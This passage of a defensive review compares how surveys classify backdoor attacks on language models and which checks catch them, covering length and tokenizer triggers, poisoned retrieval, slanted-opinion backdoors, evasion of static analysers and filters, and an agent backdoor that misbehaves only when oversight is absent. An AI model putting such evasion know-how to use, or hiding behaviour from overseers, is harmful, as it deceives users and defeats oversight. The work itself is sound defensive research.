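The model's weights are clean, so inspecting them won't reveal the backdoor. The rule is written in plain English in the system prompt, which the platform hosting the controller can read but the customer can't. Obidov and colleagues suggest that customers monitor the robot for unusual behaviour or regularly clear its list of actions, though they haven't tested either. The customer would have to clear the list very often to stop such a short trigger. Clearing it every 20 actions would interrupt a run of three actions for only 2 of its 20 possible starting points.

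*State Backdoor* (2026) uses a similar trigger, the initial position of a robot arm's joints. The attacker places no object in the scene, so checking the camera image for something unusual doesn't help. Here the attacker poisons the model's training, so the platform has no malicious system prompt to find.

#### The length of the input

A language model receives each token's position as well as its identity, so that it can process word order. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses this position information to make input length the trigger. The backdoor can activate on inputs above a certain length, within a range of lengths or at one exact length. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about 91% of the time on average. A clean model chose the attacker's answer 25% of the time, because the task was to sort news by topic and that answer was one of the topics.

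ONION's strictest setting reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only by accident. It deleted enough ordinary words to shorten the inputs from 100 tokens to 89.9 on average, so some fell below the length threshold.

STRIP, another filter, mixes a query with unrelated texts and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. In this test, inputs of 90 tokens or more activated the backdoor, and mixing added about 60 tokens. With queries of 25 to 34 tokens, many of the mixed texts were still too short to activate the backdoor, so STRIP found no clear sign of it. With queries of 65 to 70 tokens, the mixed texts were long enough, and the model gave almost the same answer every time, even though the original queries were too short to activate the backdoor. STRIP could therefore help a defender recognise a backdoored model, but as a filter it would reject harmless queries.

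BAIT also failed to flag the models. This may have little to do with length, because BAIT searches for a fixed sequence of words as the payload, and the payload here appears to have been a single topic label.

Wen and colleagues recommend giving the model texts with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. One of their experiments suggests a quicker test for defenders who can run the model themselves. They kept short texts unchanged but multiplied the tokens' position numbers, so that the tokens seemed further apart. The share of attacker-chosen answers rose from 24.2% to 81.7% when they doubled the numbers, and to 100% when they tripled them. A defender would have to run the same test on a clean model for comparison, because unusual position numbers could also disturb a clean model's answers.

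A length trigger can activate without an attacker present, because the conversation only has to get long enough. In one experiment, the payload was a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced the command correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those of at least 700. An application that asks a person to approve outgoing emails can stop such an email from being sent, whatever the trigger is.

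#### Repeated exposure

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose effects get worse as the user mentions more of eight ordinary-looking terms. After one or two terms, the model still reasons correctly. After three or four, it leaves out a necessary step, and after five or six, it makes a reasoning mistake but still gives the right answer. After seven or eight, the answer is wrong as well. A defender who checked only the answers would notice nothing until the user had mentioned at least seven terms.

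The attacker alters the software that passes queries to the model so that this software, rather than the model, keeps count and adds one of four hidden tokens to the input. The attacker also adds these tokens to the tokenizer and trains the model to behave differently for each one.

Imu and colleagues tested five defences. ONION reduced the attack's success rate at the third level from 83.33% to 60%, but left the fourth at 93.33%. Making the model check its own reasoning worked best at the fourth level, where it lowered the rate to 65%. None of the five examined the tokenizer or the surrounding software. A customer who ran the same weights with untampered software wouldn't send the hidden tokens, and comparing the tokenizer with the developer's original would reveal the four additions.

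### Where the form of the trigger is informative

Knowing a trigger's form helps a defender most in choosing an input filter. ONION is a reasonable choice for a rare word in a short query. For a syntactic trigger, the defender can rewrite the query with a more common sentence structure. Rewriting in plain prose seems suited to a style trigger, but the 35-defence table lists back-translation as untested against style. Neither ONION nor rewriting should work against a trigger that consists of meaning, since a rewrite that preserves the user's question also preserves the trigger.

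Image triggers divide similarly. *TrustVLA* (2026) presents a defence for robots, designed to restore normal behaviour when the trigger is a patch or object in one part of the image. If the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image, or is inseparable from the object the robot is handling, the defence is designed only to detect the problem and stop the robot safely.

The form matters much less to defences that change the weights. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured the average change that a trigger t causes in a model's activations h:

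TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Iwahana and colleagues then compared the directions of these changes for different triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. All the backdoors had the same payload, answering harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same form scored 0.8–1.0, and a word trigger compared with a style or syntactic trigger scored 0.6–0.8. They acknowledge that some of the similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar answers.

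Their repair uses this overlap. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, "BadMagic", and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when "BadMagic" is present. This training also substantially weakened unknown backdoors triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular question structure. The defender has to know what kind of payload to expect, but not the form of the trigger. Methods that search a finished model for a trigger depend on the trigger's form, which helps explain why none of the six diagnostic methods in the 35-defence table is marked for style triggers.

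A trigger's form also doesn't show where the rule is. Wei and colleagues planted the same style triggers through a hidden system prompt and through an adapter, so the user's query could be identical in both cases. With the hidden prompt, a biblical style worked 90% of the time on GPT-4. Reading the system prompt would expose that version, but a defender would have to examine the adapter to find the other.

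Some harmful behaviour, such as the server calls in Lai and colleagues' trigger-free experiment, has no trigger for a defender to classify or for an input filter to detect.

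## What does sorting by the attacker's goal tell a defender?

Surveys use "goal" in two senses. One is the harm the payload does, such as a wrong label, a slanted opinion, help with a dangerous request, insecure code or a malicious command. The other is a quality the attacker wants the attack to have, such as reliability or being hard to notice. Knowing the harm helps a defender decide what to look for in a model's output. The desired qualities are less useful to know, because nearly every attacker wants a backdoor that works and stays hidden.

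### Goals as qualities of the attack

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* lists four attacker objectives. Effectiveness means triggered inputs produce the payload while other inputs get normal answers. Stealthiness means the poisoned text reads naturally and gets past defences. Validity means the poisoned text stays close in meaning to the original. Universality means a backdoor in a pre-trained model keeps working after users adapt the model to different tasks.

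The survey then presents four categories of attack as based on these objectives.

| Category | What the attacker targets | Objective the survey assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| APMF | A pre-trained model that the victim will fine-tune | Universality |
| APMP | A pre-trained model, through parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Efficient injection |
| AFMT | A finished model for one task | Effectiveness, specificity and stealthiness |
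| ALLM | A large language model | Revealing threats in various scenarios |

The survey's four categories combine the stage of training, the fine-tuning method and the type of model, although its abstract says they are based on the attacker's capability and the affected stage. "Efficient injection" isn't one of the four objectives, and revealing threats is an aim of researchers, not attackers. Only AFMT has subheadings that match the objectives.

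These categories don't distinguish attacks by the harm they cause. The survey's benchmark compares attacks from all four categories on film reviews, with "positive" as the standard target label, so a classification by harm would group nearly all of them together.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish the two senses of "goal". They treat the attacker's objectives as measurable properties: success rate, performance on clean inputs, efficiency (how little poisoned data the attack needs), persistence, stealthiness, and whether a person would agree with the labels on the poisoned examples. They record the payload separately, as "poison behavior". They warn that some researchers call an attack stealthy because its text is hard to detect, and others because it poisons only a small share of the data. Persistence is the most useful of these measures to a defender, if researchers specify which defence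 or later training the backdoor survived.

### Goals as kinds of harm

Zhou and colleagues first classify attacks in general by the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and the phase of the attack. The possible goals are to compromise the model's integrity, meaning the correctness of its output, or the privacy of data. They then describe backdoor attacks on language models in general as "training-time white-box integrity attacks", and their main table of attacks has columns for capability and phase but none for goal. Sorting by goal hardly distinguishes one backdoor attack from another, because a false "positive" on a film review and a dangerous instruction to a self-driving car both count as integrity violations.

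Vassilev and colleagues use four goals for attacks on generative models:

- Availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and consistent use of the system.
- Integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of doing its job.
- Privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information.
- Misuse enablement gets around limits that the owner has placed on the system's output.

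Vassilev and colleagues list some kinds of attack several times because one technique can serve different goals. Their index puts backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, but not under misuse, although the text describes a backdoor phrase that makes a model answer any harmful request. The index doesn't list backdoors under availability either, but according to the report's publication page, there is an error on the page containing that list. The index also has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which describes how an attack arrives rather than its goal. Poisoned models are under that heading, so a customer who had downloaded one and searched only the four goals would miss the relevant entry.

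Fendley and colleagues divide payloads by how precisely the attacker specifies the output. A concrete task has a fixed result, such as a certain label or an inserted word. A meta-task only requires the output to have some property, such as containing an insult. The two kinds need different measures of success for an output y′:

concrete task: F(y′) = 1 if y′ is the target, otherwise 0

meta-task: F(y′) = φ(y′), a score from 0 to 1

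The attack success rate is the average of F over the triggered inputs. For a meta-task, two attacks can have the same average but differ in ways that matter to a defender. A rate of 60% could mean that six answers in ten were extremely insulting, or that all ten were moderately insulting.

This division helps a defender choose a monitor, because software can search for a fixed string, while detecting a property usually requires a judge. But it doesn't sort payloads by harm, since an inserted advertisement and a fixed malicious command are both concrete tasks.

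### A different check for each payload

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, compared four goals while keeping the attack route the same. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then gave them ordinary conversation and safety training. They needed a different measure for each payload. The table matches the payloads to Vassilev and colleagues' goals and adds what a company would need to run a similar check.

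| Payload | Goal | Zhang and colleagues' measure | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Availability | Perplexity above 100 according to another model | A model to score the answers |
| Repeating the prompt | Privacy | Share of the prompt that reappears in order | Its own prompt |
| Answering harmful requests | Misuse | A safety classifier's verdict | A safety classifier |
| A false fact or a preference for a brand | Integrity | Which of two opposite statements the model finds more probable | A topic to test and the model's probabilities |

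A check designed for one payload can easily miss the others. For example, a model's false claim that one printer is more reliable than another is fluent, reveals no secrets and contains nothing a safety classifier would normally flag.

The goal also affected whether the attack survived later training. The gibberish, prompt-repeating and false-belief attacks all persisted, and the gibberish attack did so even with 0.001% of the text poisoned. The attack on refusals didn't persist, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

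Other checks suit narrower tasks. For translation, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* describes a defence that estimates how probable the original sentence is, given the translation. If a backdoor has replaced the translation with an insult, the original should be very improbable. For reasoning questions, the defender can have the model set out detailed steps and check whether they agree with its final answer. This check requires only query access to the model.

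### A slanted opinion

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* examines a payload that may be impossible to recognise in any single answer. The attacker builds and distributes the model, and wants its users to think better or worse of some topic. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to slant its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, with poisoned examples making up 5% to 100% of the training data. In three of the five methods they tried, the topic alone was the trigger, while the other two also needed particular words, such as "honestly" or "truck". GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10.

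The untouched model scored 0.13. The most effective method was virtual prompt injection, in which GPT-4 writes slanted answers under an instruction such as "describe this politician negatively", and the attacker trains the model on those answers with the instruction removed. It averaged 0.37, or 0.48 when the training answers combined slanted text with a normal reply. The model scored 46% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same as before the attack. The other methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.29.

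The highest individual score, 0.61, came from a model whose MMLU result had fallen to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A routine test would have exposed that model, but not the models made by virtual prompt injection.

A single answer that scores 0.48 could be reasonable criticism, so the defender needs to look at averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, one answer at 0.48 is only 1.4 standard deviations above the untouched model's average. The average of 25 independent answers has a standard error of 0.05, so an average of 0.48 would be seven standard errors above the untouched model's. The defender also needs a fair comparison, such as a clean model's answers to the same questions, because some subjects deserve more criticism than others.

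Positive slants barely changed the score, with the most positive result at 0.10, against 0.13 for the untouched model. The researchers suggest that the model was already positive about these topics and that the positive training answers were harder for it to learn. Their scale may also have contributed, because its zero point covers both answers with "no negativity" and supportive ones, which makes a judge using it a poor tool for finding hidden advertising.

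The researchers also tested two defences. One, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It reduced the slant only partly, left virtual prompt injection fairly effective and substantially lowered MMLU scores. In some models with a positive slant, it overcorrected and made the answers more negative than the untouched model's.

CleanGen, which replaces words to which a second model assigns a much lower probability, brought the scores closer to normal with little loss of ability. This is better than we would expect for a payload of ordinary words, but the second model was an ideal comparison because it was the untouched Llama from which the researchers had made the backdoored ones. CleanGen also requires keeping two models in memory.

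### Insecure code

Insecure code is often easier to check because programmers already have tools for finding it. A static analyser examines a program without running it and can flag, for example, a database query that includes a user's text directly, which might let the user insert their own commands. The analyser can find this mistake whether or not a backdoor caused it, and the programmer should fix it either way.

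This works only for flaws the analyser can recognise. Zhou and colleagues describe CodeBreaker, an attack that used GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so it would get past standard static analysers, and disguised it further to evade more advanced detection. Their table lists static analysis and detection by a language model as "known defenses" against CodeBreaker, but that listing isn't evidence that either one stops the attack.

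Where the defender runs the analyser can also matter. According to Zhou and colleagues, another attack, TrojanPuzzle, keeps the malicious code itself out of the training data and relies on the model to substitute the missing part. Scanning the training data could therefore miss insecure code that scanning the model's suggestions could still catch.

Some payloads vary with the user. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* mentions a backdoor that releases more or less malicious code depending on the programmer's skill. A tester who writes like an expert might not see the code a beginner would get.

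### Audits before release

An audit also works better for some behaviours than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess when asked. Some behaviours appeared in many answers and others only in particular situations, so not all were backdoors with a distinct trigger. An AI investigator ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of up to ten guesses was correct.

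With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which show up in normal answers. It found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 investigations, but in 41 of 64 when it also had summaries of longer test conversations. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, adding these summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. Knowing what kind of behaviour to look for can therefore help an auditor choose a better test; without that knowledge, the auditor should use several.

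Audit success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue, raised overall success to 58.0%. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Knowing the attacker's goal would therefore not have been enough to predict whether the audit would succeed.

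### Who sets off the payload

A defender can often infer from the attacker's goal who will activate the backdoor. An attacker who wants to steal a system prompt or get help with a dangerous request usually has to see the answer, and so will probably send the trigger themselves. An attacker who wants to spread a slanted opinion needs other people to see the answer, and can let those people activate the backdoor.

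In discussing predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the testing data. This doesn't fit attacks in which an ordinary user supplies the trigger. Fendley and colleagues include such attacks under the term "identity trigger", which means that the attacker leaves the input unchanged when the model is in use. For example, a user's question about OpenAI can activate a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, between active attacks, which need a trigger in the input, and passive attacks, which start when the agent meets a certain condition in its environment.

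The trigger may also come from someone who is neither the attacker nor the usual user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put a gibberish trigger on its own web pages to stop language models from using those pages. An application that retrieved such a page would fail while answering an innocent question.

Blocking suspicious accounts can help when attackers send the triggers themselves, but it does little when innocent users send them. A common trigger does, however, give the defender more evidence. If one query in 1,000 concerns the target topic, a sample of 25,000 queries will produce about 25 relevant answers, enough for the comparison of averages described above. A trigger string that only the attacker knows might never appear in such a sample.

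In Zhang and colleagues' false-belief attack, any user who asks about the topic can get the false answer. They don't call it a backdoor, because it has no trigger and changes the model's behaviour for everyone.

### Can a defender know the goal in advance?

One objection to sorting by goal is that attackers don't disclose their goals. In the agent attack that downloads a script, the attacker can change the goal after the model's release by changing the script. A defender who waits to learn the goal may not learn it until the attack has done damage.

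However, a company that deploys a model knows which harms its system makes possible. A coding agent with a terminal and an internet connection can reveal a prompt, write insecure code or run a malicious command, while a classifier that can return only "positive" or "negative" can do none of these. The company can restrict those actions without guessing what a particular attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage its output can do.

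The same knowledge helps the company judge how severe a successful attack would be, because the harm depends on where the model is used as well as on the payload. A malicious command is only text in a chatbot that can't run it, but an agent may execute it before anyone has read it. Wrongly labelling a text "positive" does little damage on a film site and more in a filter that decides which threats a moderator sees.

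Listing the possible harms works best for a system with a narrow purpose. A general chatbot can express an opinion on almost anything. Testing one for bias on 1,000 topics, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, would produce about ten false alarms on average even if the model were clean. The developer of a base model has an even harder task, because it can't foresee every product that customers will build.

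Some backdoors also react to the defence. Zhou and colleagues describe one that lets an agent detect human overseers and misbehave only when effective oversight is absent. A company that tests an agent under close supervision and then leaves it unattended could miss this misbehaviour. It is safer to keep the same limits on the agent's actions whether or not it is supervised.

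## Why do the surveys put the same attack in different categories?

The BadEdit attack directly changes a small share of a finished model's weights, without retraining. Three surveys agree on how it works but put it in different categories. Zhao and colleagues file it under full-parameter fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues under pre-training, and Qin Liu and colleagues under inference-time threats.

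The table compares seven surveys. *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao and colleagues) first appeared in June 2024, and a journal published it in 2025 under a slightly different title. *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with neural networks in general and ends with language models. *Backdoor threats in large language models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks and defences on the same basis, which the keyword "LLM life cycle" suggests is the stage of the model's life.

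| Survey | Date | Scope | Attacks sorted by | Defences sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2023 | Language models in communication networks | Text that carries the trigger | No defence chapter |
| *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* | 2023, revised 2024 | Language models of all sizes | Attacker's capability and affected stage | Inspecting samples or the model |
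| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | Large language models | Fine-tuning method | Detecting poisoned samples or modifying the model |
| Qin Liu and colleagues | 2024 | Large language models | Training or inference time | Training or inference time, with a separate chapter on detection |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2025 | Large language models, some of which also read images | Pipeline stage | Before or after training, and proactive or reactive |
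| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | Neural networks in general, then language models | Kind of network, then strategy | Kind of network, then strategy |
| *Backdoor threats in large language models* | 2025 | Large language models, compared with older deep learning | Apparently the stage of the model's life | The same |

### Seven attacks in four surveys

The surveys also put attacks other than BadEdit in different categories. Wang and Shu's TA2 attacks a model's activations, and PoisonedRAG plants false documents for a search component to retrieve. ProAttack trains a model to react to a certain prompt, while TrojLLM queries a model to find a malicious prompt, without altering the model. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tune a model so that its backdoor works when a user later teaches it a task with worked examples. The Composite Backdoor Attack spreads several trigger words over the instruction and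 the input, and needs all of them to be present.

A dash means that the survey doesn't place the attack.

| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures* | Main cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Full-parameter | Pre-training | Inference time | Large language models: model editing | Different starting points for dating it |
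| TA2 | No fine-tuning | Pre-training | Inference time | Large language models: model editing | Definitions that expect the weights to change |
| PoisonedRAG | Full-parameter | Inference | Inference time | – | Inconsistency |
| ProAttack | Full-parameter | Fine-tuning | Under trigger types only | Parameter-efficient: prompt-tuning | Several properties, one heading |
| TrojLLM | Parameter-efficient | Inference | – | Large language models: API | Different ideas of what counts as tuning |
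| Kandpal and colleagues | Full-parameter | Inference | Inference time | Large language models: in-context learning | Planting or activation dated |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Parameter-efficient | Fine-tuning in the text, pre-training in the table | – | Large language models: multimodal | Several properties, plus inconsistency |

The surveys agree much more about attacks that poison a fine-tuning dataset. For example, all three surveys with a heading for instruction tuning under attacks on large language models put virtual prompt injection there. Most of the disagreement is about attacks that tamper with something other than training data, or that occur after the original training.

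### Do the weights have to change?

Yang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* all define a backdoor attack with a formula in which the attacker looks for new model weights θ. Liu and colleagues define it as contaminating the model's training data. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the attacker generally tampers with training and has white-box access (full access to the model's internals). Black-box attacks require only sending queries, and gray-box attacks fall in between.

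All five surveys then include attacks that don't fit their definitions. Of the 31 attacks in Zhou and colleagues' main table, only 11 are labeled simply "white-box". Six are labeled black-box, two are labeled both, and 12 are labeled gray-box.

The formula has no place for what some of these attacks change. BadEdit does choose new weights θ. TA2 leaves θ alone and adds a set of numbers v to the activations h while the model runs:

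h′ = h + v

PoisonedRAG leaves both alone and chooses a document d. In the notation of the original formula, its problem is roughly

d* = arg min over d of ℓ(f(x ⊕ d; θ), t)

where x is the question the attacker wants to control, t is the attacker's answer, and the weights θ stay fixed. There is one further condition, which is that the search component must actually retrieve d when somebody asks x. A false document that would fool the model is useless if the model never reads it.

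A survey that starts from θ must still assign v and d to a category. Zhou and colleagues put TA2 in their part on model editing, even though they say this part covers only methods that modify the weights. Zhao and colleagues label TA2 "no fine-tuning", which is the most helpful of the four labels here because a defender can infer from it that the weight files may be clean.

TrojLLM is harder to classify. It uses reinforcement learning to search for a trigger and a prompt that work together, using only the target model's answers. Zhao and colleagues probably call it parameter-efficient because that category includes prompt-tuning, and TrojLLM also optimises a prompt. But prompt-tuning requires access to the model's internals, while TrojLLM can attack a rented model and produces a prompt that the application's builder can read and replace. "Inference" and "API" therefore describe the defender's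 situation better.

Some surveys use the term "backdoor" much more broadly. Yang and colleagues include advICL, which swaps characters in the worked examples for similar-looking ones so that the model makes mistakes. This attack plants no rule in the model and gives the attacker no trigger to use later. Zhou and colleagues include GCG and GCQ, two methods of searching for strings that make a finished model misbehave, and label both "pre-training". But GCQ can work by querying a remote model, and the model they list for it is GPT-3.5, which had finished pre-training long before. I'd call these adversarial examples, and a defender who scanned the weights for a planted rule because of the "pre-training" label would waste their time.

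### Which event gets the date?

Even two surveys that both sort by time can disagree, because "when did the attack happen?" has several reasonable answers. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, as one of BadEdit's targets. The sequence could go like this:

1. The developer pre-trains GPT-J and publishes it.
2. The attacker downloads it, edits some weights and publishes the altered copy.
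3. The victim downloads the copy, and perhaps fine-tunes it.
4. People use the model, and somebody enters the trigger.

BadEdit happens in step 2. Zhou and colleagues call it a pre-training attack, perhaps because it comes before the victim's fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues, who use only two periods, call it an inference-time threat because the original developer has finished training. Neither survey has a heading for tampering between training and download.

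A defender who relied on either label would check the wrong thing. "Pre-training" suggests searching GPT-J's training text, which was clean, and "inference time" suggests checking prompts and documents. The obvious check is to compare the downloaded weights with the ones the developer published. This check matters more for BadEdit than for most attacks because Zhou and colleagues' table lists the usual detection and mitigation methods as ineffective or inapplicable against it.

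In Kandpal and colleagues' attack, the attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data, and the backdoor takes effect when a user gives the model worked examples. The surveys by Zhou and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both mention the fine-tuning but classify the attack under inference.

I don't think this classification can be right, because every backdoor takes effect at inference. If activation decided the category, every backdoor would be an inference-time attack. Liu and colleagues also define inference-time attacks as ones that work on clean models, which rules this one out. A defender who trusted the label and checked the worked examples might find nothing wrong with them, because the backdoor is in the weights. Zhao and colleagues' label, "full-parameter", is much more accurate.

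An attack is harder to classify when the attacker acts while the model is in use but the weights change later. Chen and colleagues showed how an attacker could poison a model through the prompts that users send. One method selects existing prompts that lead to toxic answers but still earn high rewards, and the other adds an optimised prefix and a trigger word to a prompt. If the developer then uses those prompts in reinforcement learning, the model learns to give toxic answers when the trigger appears.

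Zhou and colleagues put this attack under inference, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures* puts it under reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both choices are reasonable, because the poison reached the developer while the model was in use and entered the weights during training. A developer could stop the attack either by screening users' prompts before training on them or by testing the model afterwards, so I'd want to know both when the poison reached the developer and when it entered the weights.

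### Headings made for smaller models

Three of the four categories in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* suit the classifiers that most early research used. The fourth, for large language models, has ten subheadings: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in-context learning, agents, API access, chain-of-thought reasoning, model editing, retrieval, multimodal models and transferable attacks.

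The ten subheadings divide attacks by several different properties. Instruction tuning is a kind of training, API access is a level of access, and "multimodal" describes what the model can read, so one attack could easily belong under three subheadings. BadEdit, TA2, TrojLLM and Kandpal and colleagues' attack are all in the fourth category. They have the size of the victim model in common, but a defender would need to look at the running software for TA2, the prompt for TrojLLM and the weights for the other two.

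An attack on the tokenizer by Huang and colleagues also fits poorly into the older categories. In one version, the attacker changes the tokenizer's dictionary so that, when a user types a trigger word, the model receives a word with roughly the opposite meaning. The survey notes that the attack requires no training but files it under "attacking final model with training", presumably because the victim is a finished classifier and the attacker can alter whatever they like. Zhou and colleagues put what appears to be the same attack under inference, in a section on poisoned knowledge bases, next to attacks that plant false documents.

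Either heading could mislead a defender. In the survey's comparison of attacks on film reviews, the tokenizer attack succeeded 81.25% of the time, and the perplexity of the triggered text didn't change, because the attacker doesn't have to alter the text. According to the survey, inspecting samples can't detect the attack. Neither heading suggests comparing the tokenizer with the developer's original, which is a more promising check.

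### Several properties, one heading

A survey can correctly classify ProAttack in at least three ways. Suppose the payload is a "positive" label on negative film reviews. The attacker puts a particular question, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", before some positive reviews in the training data and leaves their correct labels in place. The model learns to associate the question with the label "positive", so it labels a negative review positive when the same question comes before it. A person checking the training data would see natural questions and correct labels.

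Yang and colleagues correctly call this attack prompt-triggered. Zhao and colleagues classify it as full-parameter fine-tuning. Shuai Zhao was the lead author of both the attack paper and the survey, so he should know how the training worked. Zhou and colleagues put it under fine-tuning, in a section on prompt-based attacks.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures* files ProAttack under parameter-efficient methods, as a form of prompt-tuning. This classification is more doubtful, and the confusion seems to come from the word "prompt". ProAttack keeps the prompt text fixed and trains the model's weights to fit it, whereas prompt-tuning usually keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt. The survey separates fixed text prompts from trained ones but keeps both under the same heading.

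Some of the differences come from the surveys' intended readers. Yang and colleagues write for people who run communication networks and rely on other companies' datasets, computing platforms and models. These readers want to know which of the things they feed into a model someone could have tampered with, so classifying attacks by kind of text makes sense for them. Zhao and colleagues are more interested in how much computing an attack takes, for which it matters little whether the trigger is a prompt or a rare word.

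The Composite Backdoor Attack also fits more than one category. The attacker trains it with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, so the label "parameter-efficient" is correct. It also works on models that read images, so "multimodal" is correct too. The attacker splits the trigger between the instruction and the input, which is the attack's most important property for an input filter, but neither label covers it.

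### Some placements are just inconsistent

No difference of viewpoint explains why Zhou and colleagues' text and table disagree about the Composite Backdoor Attack. It isn't the only such case:

| Attack | Stage in the text | Stage in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |
| SynGhost | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |
| CodeBreaker | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
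| ALANCA | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |

That is four of the 31 attacks in the table, or about 13%. For ALANCA, both answers look wrong. It sends a limited number of queries to a trained code model to search for small changes to a program that make the model produce wrong output, so it doesn't involve training.

The other surveys also have mistakes. Liu and colleagues list BadChain as a training-time threat and describe it as inserting a malicious reasoning step during training, but BadChain puts the step in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues put PoisonedRAG under full-parameter fine-tuning, which is also hard to defend, since the attack only adds documents and changes no weights. A heading about fine-tuning would suit some related attacks that Liu and colleagues mention, which train a backdoor into the retriever, the component that chooses which documents the model sees.

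The labels for the attacker's access aren't reliable either. Zhou and colleagues call BadEdit gray-box and ProAttack white-box, while *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures* labels BadEdit white-box and ProAttack gray-box. Zhou and colleagues explain gray-box in terms of access to the model's internals, so it is a strange label for BadEdit, which writes directly to the model's weights.

I don't think the surveys are careless overall, since each covers dozens of attacks, often from papers that describe their own setting vaguely. But a defender should read the paragraph that describes an attack before relying on its category, because the paragraph is usually right even when the heading is wrong. For example, Liu and colleagues correctly state that Kandpal and colleagues' attack involved fine-tuning the model.

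### Why the category doesn't lead to a list of defences

The surveys usually classify defences by a different criterion from the one they use for attacks, so knowing an attack's category often doesn't lead a defender directly to the relevant defences. For example, Zhao and colleagues and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures* both divide defences into those applied to samples and those applied to models, which cuts across their categories of attack.

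Liu and colleagues divide both attacks and defences into training time and inference time. Within training-time defences, they use subheadings that look like Zhao and colleagues' categories of attack, including "full-parameter fine-tuning" and "parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Matching the two by name can lead a defender to the wrong defence. For example, Zhao and colleagues class PoisonedRAG as a full-parameter attack. A defender who looked under "full-parameter fine-tuning" in Liu and colleagues' survey would find advice to retrain the model on clean data. But PoisonedRAG leaves the model clean and adds false documents to the collection it draws on. Those documents would still be there after retraining, and the model could still repeat what they say.

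Zhou and colleagues use "pre-training" for both attacks and defences, but with different meanings. In their attack chapter, it means the stage before fine-tuning. Their defence chapter has only two stages, pre-training and post-training, and "pre-training" there seems to cover most of what happens before deployment. For example, they class Honeypot as a pre-training defence, although it works against fine-tuning attacks by adding a module that absorbs the backdoor while a developer fine-tunes a model on poisoned data.

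Even this broader meaning doesn't fit every defence in the pre-training group. The group includes BEEAR, which repairs a finished model, and a defence by Shuai Zhao's team that uses a second copy of the model to reject suspicious inputs while the model is in use. "Post-training" is just as confusing, because Natanzi and Tang use it for the alignment training that follows pre-training. A developer who wanted to protect alignment training and searched Zhou and colleagues' post-training defences would find ONION and CleanGen, which filter queries and answers.

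Zhou and colleagues' table of attacks is more useful than their headings here, because it has a column of known defences for each attack. If the stage of an attack determined the defence, the entries in this column would fall into three groups. They don't. ONION appears beside attacks from both the pre-training and the fine-tuning stage, and the text recommends a perplexity filter against an inference attack that uses "cf". What these attacks share is text that might look odd to a language model. (Even then, the table notes that one of them can evade ONION.)

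The entry for TrojLLM is stranger, because the table labels it a black-box inference attack but lists fine-pruning as a known defence. Fine-pruning deletes neurons, so someone renting the model can't use it, and the attack leaves no backdoor in the weights to remove. Replacing the poisoned prompt would be easier. The table lists no defence for ten of the 31 attacks.

*Backdoor threats in large language models* classifies attacks and defences on the same basis, which should make them easier to compare. That wouldn't be enough to match defences to attacks, because a defence can act at a different stage from the attack it stops, as ONION often does.

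### Three labels for each flaw

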